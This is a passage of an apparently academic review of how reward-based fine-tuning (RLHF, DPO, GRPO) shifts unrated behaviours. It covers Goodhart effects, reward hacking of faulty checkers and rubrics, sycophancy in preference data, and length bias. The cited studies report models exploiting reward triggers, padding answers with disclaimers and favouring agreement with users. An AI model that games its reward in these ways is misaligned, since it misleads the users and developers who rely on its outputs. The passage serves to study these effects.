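The formula also assumes that Z, the average of e^(βr), is finite. This assumption fails if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). Z is then infinite for every positive β, so no tilted policy exists.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty does little to restrain reward when rewards are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. They construct it by moving about c/t of the probability to rewards above t, which adds roughly c to the mean. The KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

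For example, suppose that a reward above t has probability 1/t². A policy that gets a reward above 10,000 on one response in a thousand gains at least about 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.01. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. If both parts are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty for diverging from the base policy increases utility without bound. They acknowledge that independence probably does not hold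 in practice. The heavy-tail result also shows only that such policies exist, and whether training finds one depends on how it proceeds.

With a heavy tail, the size of the rise in reward no longer indicates how much an unrated behaviour moves. In the example above, the average reward rises sharply but only one response in a thousand changes. The rate of hedging can therefore move by at most 0.1 percentage points, which someone monitoring average behaviour would barely notice.

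Kwa and colleagues found little sign of this problem in the two reward models they examined, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. Its scores for random sequences of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for sequences with extreme rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A reward model with a limited context length has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but they could behave that way over the range that matters. Both reward models are small by current standards, and the result may not hold for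 larger ones.

### Behaviours that the base policy almost never shows

Because of the factor p(1 − p), the frequency of a yes-or-no behaviour barely changes at first if its base rate p is near zero or one. The behaviour's covariance with reward also equals p times its conditional advantage, which is the mean reward of the responses that show it minus the mean reward of all responses.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty reward checkers, describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that fits this. The team trained models on arithmetic with checkers that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain trigger. The damage to accuracy tracked the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its conditional advantage. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. When it was the opening "Certainly", accuracy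 levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because its advantage was too small.

Tilting reweights every response the model could give, but training acts only on the responses it samples. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses and a run samples 8,000, there is a 45% chance that the run never sees it. Whether the behaviour spreads may then depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi report ten runs, differing only in random seed, in which a model was trained against an AI judge that sometimes accepted empty answers. The formula predicts the same outcome for all ten, but in five of them the model collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers.

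When a behaviour is rare in the base policy's responses, an audit of those responses can miss a large effect of the reward on it, because there are almost no examples to score. The behaviour's frequency may also barely change early in training, then rise sharply once the behaviour is common enough for training to reinforce it.

### Parameters that prompts share

The tilting formula treats each prompt separately and so leaves out the effect of shared parameters. To see that effect, consider one step of gradient ascent on the average reward, with step size η. To first order, the mean of a behaviour changes by

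η · ∇E[g] · ∇E[r],

where each gradient is a list of derivatives with respect to the parameters and the dot between them is an inner product. The behaviour increases if the direction that raises the reward also raises the behaviour. Let s(x, y) be the gradient of log π(y | x), the direction that makes one particular response more probable. The change is then

η · E[(g(x′, y′) − ḡ(x′)) · (r(x, y) − r̄(x)) · s(x′, y′)·s(x, y)],

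where bars denote averages for a prompt. The pair (x, y) comes from the training prompts, and (x′, y′) comes independently from the prompts on which one measures the behaviour. The last factor, an inner product, measures how much a push towards one response also pushes towards the other.

The inner product reduces to the covariance under strict conditions. If every response to every prompt had its own logit, updates on one prompt would not affect another, and ordinary policy gradient would give Cov(g, π·A) within each prompt. Natural policy gradient removes the extra factor of π and leaves Cov(g, r). AdamW rescales each parameter's step, which changes the inner product and can change its sign.

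Training can change behaviour on a prompt it never rewarded if that prompt shares parameters with one it did. Suppose the log-odds of agreeing with the user are u₁ + v on one prompt and u₂ + v on another, and the model agrees 50% of the time on the first and 20% on the second. Training uses only the first prompt, where agreement earns an extra point. One gradient step with η = 1 raises both u₁ and v by 0.25, which increases agreement to 62% on the first prompt and 24% on the second. If v had the opposite effect on the second prompt, agreement there would fall.

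Training never applied the reward to the second prompt, so the covariance between reward and agreement on that prompt has no effect on the shift. A reward model might even penalise agreement there, in which case an audit would find a negative reward gap even though agreement increased. The reward still caused the increase, through training on the first prompt. To trace this effect, a developer has to compare gradients, or train without the suspected prompts and check whether the shift disappears. The gradient comparison is valid only for a small step, so it may not hold after thousands of updates.

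### Training that does not reach the tilted policy

The tilted policy is the best solution to an objective with a KL penalty, but training may not reach it, and some training uses a different objective. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drop the penalty when they train models on mathematics, reasoning that a rule-based checker remains accurate however far the policy moves. Without the penalty, all policies that always answer correctly score the same, whether their answers are long or short, so the path that training takes determines which one it reaches.

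DPO does aim for the tilted policy, but whether it gets there is disputed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if, for every comparison in the data,

log(π_base(chosen) / π_base(rejected)) > −β · (r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This condition requires the tilted policy to make the chosen response more probable than the rejected one. Suppose the base policy makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the chosen one, the chosen one scores one point more, and β is 2. Tilting multiplies the odds of the chosen response by e², or about 7.4, so the rejected response is still 13.5 times as likely and the condition fails. Yang and colleagues show that DPO then rewards improvement relative to the base policy. Its loss keeps falling while the rejected response is still more likely, and the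 gradient weakens before the chosen response overtakes it.

The condition matters less for predicting spillovers than for guaranteeing that a model gives higher probability to the responses people prefer. According to the paper, RLHF's optimum also gives higher probability to the rejected response in this case. If people compared every pair of responses many times, the DPO loss would be lowest when the policy's implied preferences matched theirs. For a fully flexible policy, that minimum is the tilted policy, whether or not the condition holds.

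Real datasets are much thinner than that. When people compare each pair only once, DPO can keep lowering its loss by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, so the result depends on when training stops. The comparisons also don't determine the probabilities of other responses. Suppose people prefer response A to response B and never see response C. The tilted policy assigns C a definite probability, but the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy that gives C a probability of 1% can have exactly the same loss as one that gives it 99%.

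Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where DPO lowers its loss but the chosen responses become less probable on average. The rejected responses then lose even more probability, and other responses gain it. They demonstrated this by training models to answer whether they agreed with a statement, using one prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained.

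The cause is how a network turns its internal state into words. Each word has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the state. Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state in the direction of the difference between their vectors, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out. Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". The difference between the first two is (1, 1), the same as the vector for "Yes". If the probabilities start at 85%, 10% and 5%, moving the state by this difference changes them to 69%, 1% and 30%. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but raises "Yes" even more.

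Razin and colleagues found that the same effect can make a safety-tuned model less safe. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and an automated judge labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The preference data always favoured a refusal over a non-refusal, and a reward model ranked the pairs in which both responses had the same label. The covariance account therefore predicts that training on this data will increase refusals. Instead, after DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

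For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the model learned from pairs like "No" and "Never". The reward model used to break ties did not cause the shift, because breaking ties at random gave similar results. Razin and colleagues then scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were, and trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity. This time refusal rates rose. The rule for judging which response was better had not changed, so the choice of pairs determined whether refusal rates rose or fell.

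Here a behaviour clearly moved against the preferences that training was meant to teach. An audit would have found nothing wrong with the preferences in the data. Razin and colleagues also prove that comparisons for other prompts can add to the displacement, even when their preferences are quite different, so removing the similar pairs for one prompt may not protect it.

### Algorithms that add a push of their own

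All the formulas so far assume that an algorithm moves the policy only where the reward directs it. A random reward can test this assumption. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. Such a reward has no true covariance with any behaviour, so the formulas predict that no behaviour will shift.

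Training on random rewards nevertheless raised the share of the model's answers that contained Python code, from 65% to as much as 95.6% on 500 mathematics problems. The model could not run code, so it wrote down the output it expected. Accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Before training, 61% of answers with code were correct but only 28% of those without were, so the shift towards code can account for part of the gain.

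Shao and colleagues trace the shift to clipping, a safeguard that GRPO inherits from PPO. The algorithm makes several updates from each batch of responses, and clipping stops it from pushing a token's probability further up or down once that probability has moved too far from its value when the batch was sampled, commonly by 20%. A token with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping blocks only downward pushes, once the probability is below 0.72. For a token with probability 0.1, the limits are 0.12 and 0.08, so clipping can block pushes in both directions. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so the updates that remain after clipping tend to favour tokens that were already likely.

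To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, once by disabling it directly and twice by changing the batch sizes so that each batch supported only one update. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code within 650 steps. They were also erratic, and accuracy sometimes rose or fell by chance. This is expected because random rewards will correlate slightly with some behaviours in any finite batch. Biologists call the counterpart in small populations genetic drift. Unlike the effect of clipping, drift has no preferred direction across repeated runs.

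Researchers disagree about how much of the gain in accuracy is real. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) sets out the conflicting findings, citing evidence that Qwen's training data contained some of the test problems, and experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement or did harm. Random rewards also rarely helped Llama and OLMo models in Shao and colleagues' own tests. Contamination could explain why accuracy rose, but it would not by itself explain why the model used code more often.

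Code use rose at first when the model was rewarded for correct answers, but it also rose when the rewards were random and carried no information. The covariance account can explain the first rise, because code went with correct answers, but it can't explain the second, so attributing the first rise entirely to that correlation could be a mistake. With rewards for correct answers, code use reached about 90% within 15 steps and later declined as the model got better at reasoning in words, whereas with random rewards it rose gradually and stayed high. A developer can estimate how much of a shift comes from the reward by training a second model on random rewards and comparing the two, preferably over several seeds.

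A similar problem affects length. GRPO averages its loss over the tokens in each response, which effectively divides the response's advantage by its length. Suppose two wrong answers, of 100 and 400 tokens, both have an advantage of −1. The push against the shorter answer is −0.01 and against the longer one −0.0025, so training discourages the shorter answer four times as strongly even though their rewards are identical. Among correct answers, the same division favours the shorter ones. Liu and colleagues found that the popular open-source implementations of PPO they examined also normalised by length, and had done so before GRPO existed.

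DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, gave longer responses as training went on. Liu and colleagues argue that the normalisation in GRPO may be partly responsible for this growth, which many took as a sign that the model was learning to reason at length. They removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. It kept wrong answers from growing longer and preserved the model's accuracy. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer answers than models trained only on correct ones, which points to the same cause.

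One can repair the covariance formula for this case by replacing the reward with A/L, the advantage divided by the length L. Because advantages average zero, the first-order change in mean length is

η · Cov(L, A/L) = −η · E[L] · E[A/L].

If correct and incorrect answers have the same distribution of lengths, E[A/L] is zero. Correct answers get shorter and incorrect ones get longer, but the two effects cancel in the average, so the bias may be hard to see in overall length. In a small test on 100 school-level mathematics problems, *R²PO* (2026) compared a GRPO model early and later in training. Incorrect answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212.

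The balance depends on details of the algorithm that are unrelated to the reward. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports that the bias has only a modest effect in GRPO, because correct and incorrect responses contribute about equally to each step. GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens, discards many more tokens and leaves the correct responses dominant, so answers tend to keep getting shorter. The same checker could therefore appear to reward long answers under one algorithm and short ones under another.

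## What audits of preference data and reward models show

Clipping and length normalisation can shift a behaviour whatever the reward is, but other spillovers come from the reward itself. When a reward model is trained on ratings, a behaviour's covariance with reward must come either from the ratings or from how the reward model generalised from them. Researchers can examine both without training a policy, by checking which kinds of response people choose and which kinds the reward model scores highly.

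### Which comparisons create a reward gap

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the base policy's responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. A comparison between two agreeing responses gives no direct information about whether people prefer agreement to correction. Only a mixed pair, with one response of each kind, does that. Shapira and colleagues therefore define the mixed-pair bias statistic as

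B(x) = E[log(P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁))],

where y₁ is a random agreeing response from the base policy and y₀ a random correcting one. The logarithm is the log-odds that the agreeing response wins. It is 0 if raters choose that response half the time, 0.41 if they choose it 60% of the time and 4.6 if they choose it 99% of the time.

Their Theorem 4 covers an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons, a fully flexible reward model and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The difference between two responses' rewards then equals the log-odds that one is preferred to the other, so B(x) equals the reward gap between agreement and correction. Multiplying this gap by p(1 − p), where p is the base policy's rate of agreement, gives the covariance that determines the first-order shift.

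Log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches unanimity, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses are polite confirmations, which beat any correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. A random agreeing response then wins 54% of its comparisons with corrections, but agreement has the lower average reward, since B is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.09. Very weak optimisation therefore makes agreement rarer, whereas an auditor who counted wins would have predicted the opposite.

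In this example, however, counting wins gives the right direction once β exceeds about 0.1. A very low score can at most remove the fawning responses, while the polite confirmations keep gaining probability as β grows.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing responses, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. Raters choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time and c over b 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. B is +0.32, mostly because of the 98% preference for b over d, but the best-fitting reward model scores the agreeing responses 0.07 lower on average than the corrections.

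Theorem 5 limits how far the two can diverge. If every win probability on mixed pairs, both the true one and the reward model's estimate, lies between δ and 1 − δ, then

reward gap ≥ B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error of the estimates. This guarantee is easily lost. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22. A uniform 55% preference for agreement gives a B of only 0.20, so the theorem could not rule out a negative gap.

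### Why raters might prefer agreement

A rater may choose an answer that agrees with the user because it feels more supportive, or because the rater holds the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the responses. That person holds any misconception in the prompt, whereas an independent rater would be less likely to share it. The conjecture, which Shapira and colleagues did not test, implies that developers could reduce sycophancy by having different people write prompts and rate answers.

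*From Preference Data to Personalization* measures people's preference for agreement in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. In Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), visitors to a public site compare two anonymous chatbots. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses. A language model used a seven-step scale to grade how far each response validated the user's claim. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

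| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The figures for all claims include many ties, especially in Community Alignment, where the two responses were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, raters preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The differences between datasets do not test the conjecture about prompt authors, because raters took the user's role in all three.

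Agreement is often the right response, so raters' overall preference for it overstates the evidence that they reward flattery. The paper concludes that the evidence weakens the simple story that people train models to flatter because they generally like agreement. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured validation even more for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The paper also notes that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to favour agreement in general. It could then favour agreement with false claims too, and Shapira and colleagues did find that public reward models scored agreement above correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake.

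### Finding preferences that nobody listed

Researchers can audit for agreement only if they think of it beforehand. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds features without a predefined list. They converted the two responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network learns to reconstruct each input from a few active features, here about four out of 32. For each feature, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strong and described what set the responses apart. The researchers kept a description only if another model could use it to predict the feature in new pairs.

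One audit examined seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The features on which paired responses differ are a dataset's "measurable" preferences, and those that predict which response people chose are its "expressed" preferences. If paired responses never differ in some behaviour, the ratings don't determine the reward for that behaviour, and any score the reward model gives it comes from generalisation.

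How developers generate responses limits what a model can learn from raters. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and often differed in whether they engaged with a topic such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which was prompted for four answers with diverse values. Those answers differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice, and less in style than PRISM's did.

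Movva and colleagues estimated the expressed preferences with a logistic regression that controlled for the difference in word count. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower a response's predicted chance of winning was when it showed a feature more than the other response did, rather than less.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
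| HH-RLHF | engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | uses Markdown headings, lists or bold | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |

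These few features predict much of what people choose. On average across the datasets, their improvement over guessing was 67% of that achieved by a fine-tuned reward model. When Community Alignment's annotators explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The datasets sometimes record opposite preferences about the same behaviour. HH-RLHF's raters preferred a model to deflect unethical requests, while the strongest preference in Chatbot Arena was against refusing. Movva and colleagues also had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same list of features. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, which PRISM's raters disliked more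 than any other feature on the list. Many developers train on mixtures of such datasets, so the direction in which an unrated behaviour shifts may depend on the proportions.

Averages within a dataset also hide disagreement between people. Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of these annotators preferred paragraphs.

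Holding length constant helps to identify what raters respond to, but a spillover also depends on other features that tend to accompany the behaviour. Refusals, for example, are usually short, so if raters also prefer longer answers, refusals are rewarded even less than the 31-point effect would indicate.

### What people say they want

Raters can reward a behaviour they don't mention when asked what they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied this in the PRISM dataset, whose participants first rated the importance of seven attributes, including factuality, safety and creativity, and then scored up to four responses to each of their opening prompts. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses. It compares responses to the same prompt, as the covariance account requires, and adjusts for which model wrote each response and its position on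 the screen.

Length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey had not mentioned it. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. Scores were also 3.69 points higher for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 points higher for lists and headings, but 2.14 points lower for the language of refusals and disclaimers. Kirk and colleagues likewise got longer replies from models trained on PRISM ratings.

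Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who called an attribute important gave more weight to a text-based measure of it, such as a count of cautious phrases for safety. On average they did not. Each standard deviation of stated importance changed the weight by 0.09 points (standard error 0.08). But people gave higher scores to models that other participants had perceived as strong on the attributes they valued, with an average effect of 0.93 points. This suggests that people's stated priorities were related to their ratings, but that the text-based measures mostly failed to capture the relationship.

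In the same data, participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. A rater who tries to reward factuality may therefore also reward length, even when told to judge only factuality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features instead of evaluating the answer carefully.

Participants' concrete requests predicted how much weight they gave length better than their abstract priorities did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when rating later ones. Asking raters directly about length and formatting may therefore reveal preferences that a survey about helpfulness or safety would miss.

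### Slight preferences and large differences in reward

Human preferences for unrated features are often weak. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule favouring the longer response reproduces only about 57% of the choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% of those in PRISM. In the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

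A reward model can nevertheless score two kinds of response very differently. In an early example, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored expressions of certainty ("strengtheners") and uncertainty ("weakeners") in answers to questions about capital cities. Answers that opened with a plain statement such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for strengtheners such as "I'm certain it's" and −1.86 for weakeners such as "I think it's". Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.9-point gap between plain statements and weakeners means that a rater would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time.

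The datasets behind that reward model showed a much milder preference. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and strengtheners in 2.72% and 2.95% respectively. This does not prove that the reward model exaggerated what raters wanted, because responses in the datasets differed in many other ways, which dilutes the effect of a hedge. In the test, the reward model had little to score besides the opening phrase. A hedge may also be less welcome in an answer about a capital city than in one about a medical diagnosis. The large gap in the test might therefore shrink in full answers to harder questions.

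Zhou and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-3. When prompted to express their confidence, the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning used more weakeners than strengtheners, but the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models, but the chat models had undergone both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. The reversal could occur even though strengtheners scored below plain statements, because they scored well above weakeners. Optimisation would therefore raise their frequency relative to weakeners, even if both became rarer.

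Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared word choice in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B by having them continue almost 10,000 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51 times in the tuned model's. "Underscore" rose from 4 to 125. The tuned model had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether human preferences caused the increases.

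Juzek and Ward therefore ran a rating experiment. The tuned model wrote hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and they selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. They recruited 400 participants, mostly from Africa because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding careless responses, they kept 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

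Even this slight preference could in theory have a large effect. A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a log-odds of 0.096. If the two kinds of abstract had the same reward distribution except for a shift of that size, tilting at InstructGPT's β of 50 would multiply the odds of the wordier kind by about 120. Real training may stop far short of the tilted policy.

The result for "nuanced", the word whose use had increased most, complicates the explanation. Participants chose the version with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. If so, ratings collected now may differ from the earlier ratings that led the model to use it. The paired abstracts could also have differed in sentence structure or other unmeasured features.

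### From association to cause

A feature can predict raters' choices without causing them. Sustainability had −34 points in Community Alignment, and after reading the responses, Movva and colleagues concluded that it was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators identified as centrist or left-leaning. A model can learn the association whatever its cause, so training on similar prompts could still make sustainability rarer. But the cause matters for other prompts, because a reward model that penalises sustainability everywhere will be wrong when someone asks how to cut their emissions.

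The identity of the model that wrote a response is another possible confounder. Chatbot Arena usually pairs two different models, so if better models also use more Markdown, voters could appear to like formatting when they like something else about those models. Chen and colleagues could check for this kind of problem because PRISM's participants rated two samples from the same model in the later turns of a conversation. The association between length and score kept its direction but fell from 5.56 points to 1.84. The smaller figure is closer to the one relevant to the covariance account, because training selects only among one policy's own responses.

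Researchers can better isolate a feature's effect by editing responses to change that feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's and reward models' preferences between responses rewritten to differ in a chosen feature. By the paper's measure, the reward models departed from human judgements by more than 50% for vagueness and for jargon, but by only about 15% for structured formatting. They favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did. Checking the ratings alone would therefore miss some of the features that a reward model rewards.

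Chatbot Arena's preference against refusals came largely from pairs in which one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on up to 1,000 pairs where this contrast was strongest and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on the other parts of the test did not change significantly. The original labels therefore caused much of the reward model's preference for unsafe answers.

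The experiment did not include training a policy against the corrected reward, so it does not show that a chatbot would refuse more often. DPO lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiments even though the data favoured refusing.

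## Training experiments that reward one thing and measure another

Researchers can audit a reward model to identify what training is likely to encourage, but they have to train a policy to find out what changes. In the basic experiment, they train a model on one objective and measure some other behaviour before and after. A change could come from the objective or from fine-tuning of any kind, which can alter a model's style or erode its knowledge. To separate the two, researchers can add a second run that differs only in what it rewards, or select among a model's answers without changing its weights.

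### Helpfulness and length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train Llama 7B models for helpfulness on three datasets, with a separate reward model for each. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to general questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. For RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, using one prompt that asked for a better reply and one that asked for a worse reply. The trained models' answers grew longer in all three settings.

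Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with 1 − |length/L − 1|, which depends only on the answer's length and peaks at a target length L. For comparison, they also drew eight answers from the untrained model and kept the longest. Raters simulated with OpenAI models compared each set of answers with the untrained model's on 500 test prompts per dataset.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
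|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens, before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens, learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Mean tokens, longest of eight | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the gain. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated raters may simply have liked long answers. But on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer answers than length-only training did, and the raters liked them much less. Training for length must therefore have changed something else that the raters liked. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible, because repetitive padding is improbable under the base policy and the penalty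 therefore pushes the model to gain length by adding description. When they removed the penalty, the win rates on these two datasets fell to 53% and 51%. In this experiment, answer quality improved as a side effect of rewarding length, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

To see how much of the increase in the learned reward came from length, they also sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured the improvement within each band. Improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the increase on WebGPT and 27% on RLCD, but 53% on Stack, where the model's answers were already close to the length limit before training.

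Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO can also make answers longer by far more than the training data would suggest. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF's conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens in the conversations and 37.9 in the summaries, compared with 75.7 and 35.2 for rejected ones. Yet the trained models' answers were about twice as long on average, and many were longer than almost anything in the data. Weakening the KL penalty lengthened them further.

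A gap of four tokens is compatible with a large shift if optimisation is strong, since length in the conversations had a standard deviation of about 74 tokens. But the tilting formula may not explain the shift. The responses in the data did not come from the model that Park and colleagues trained, so the gap between them does not measure the base policy's covariance. DPO also leaves the probabilities of unseen answers undetermined. Park and colleagues link the growth in length to extrapolation beyond the data, but they did not run a comparison that would separate its effect from that of the preferences.

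Recent training often uses rubrics, which list requirements for a particular prompt, such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. An AI judge, called the verifier, marks each requirement as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with such rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. In the medical run with the paper's more accurate verifier, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

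The rubrics may explain this growth. Items that asked for something to be present ("presence" items) carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that penalised errors or unwanted content ("absence" items) carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence items that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can satisfy an item like this by adding a sentence, which rarely works for absence items.

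Mahmoud and colleagues also correlated rubric scores with length across 500 prompts and eight stages of training, after subtracting each prompt's mean. The correlation was 0.53 for presence items and about zero for absence items. Subtracting the means removes differences between prompts but not the trend over time, so any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The result therefore adds little to the fact that length and presence scores both rose. Measuring the covariance that matters for spillover would require comparing several responses to the same prompt from the same stage of training.

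Three frontier models compared the final model's answers with the original model's. When they used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, changed as follows:

| Dimension | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
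| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

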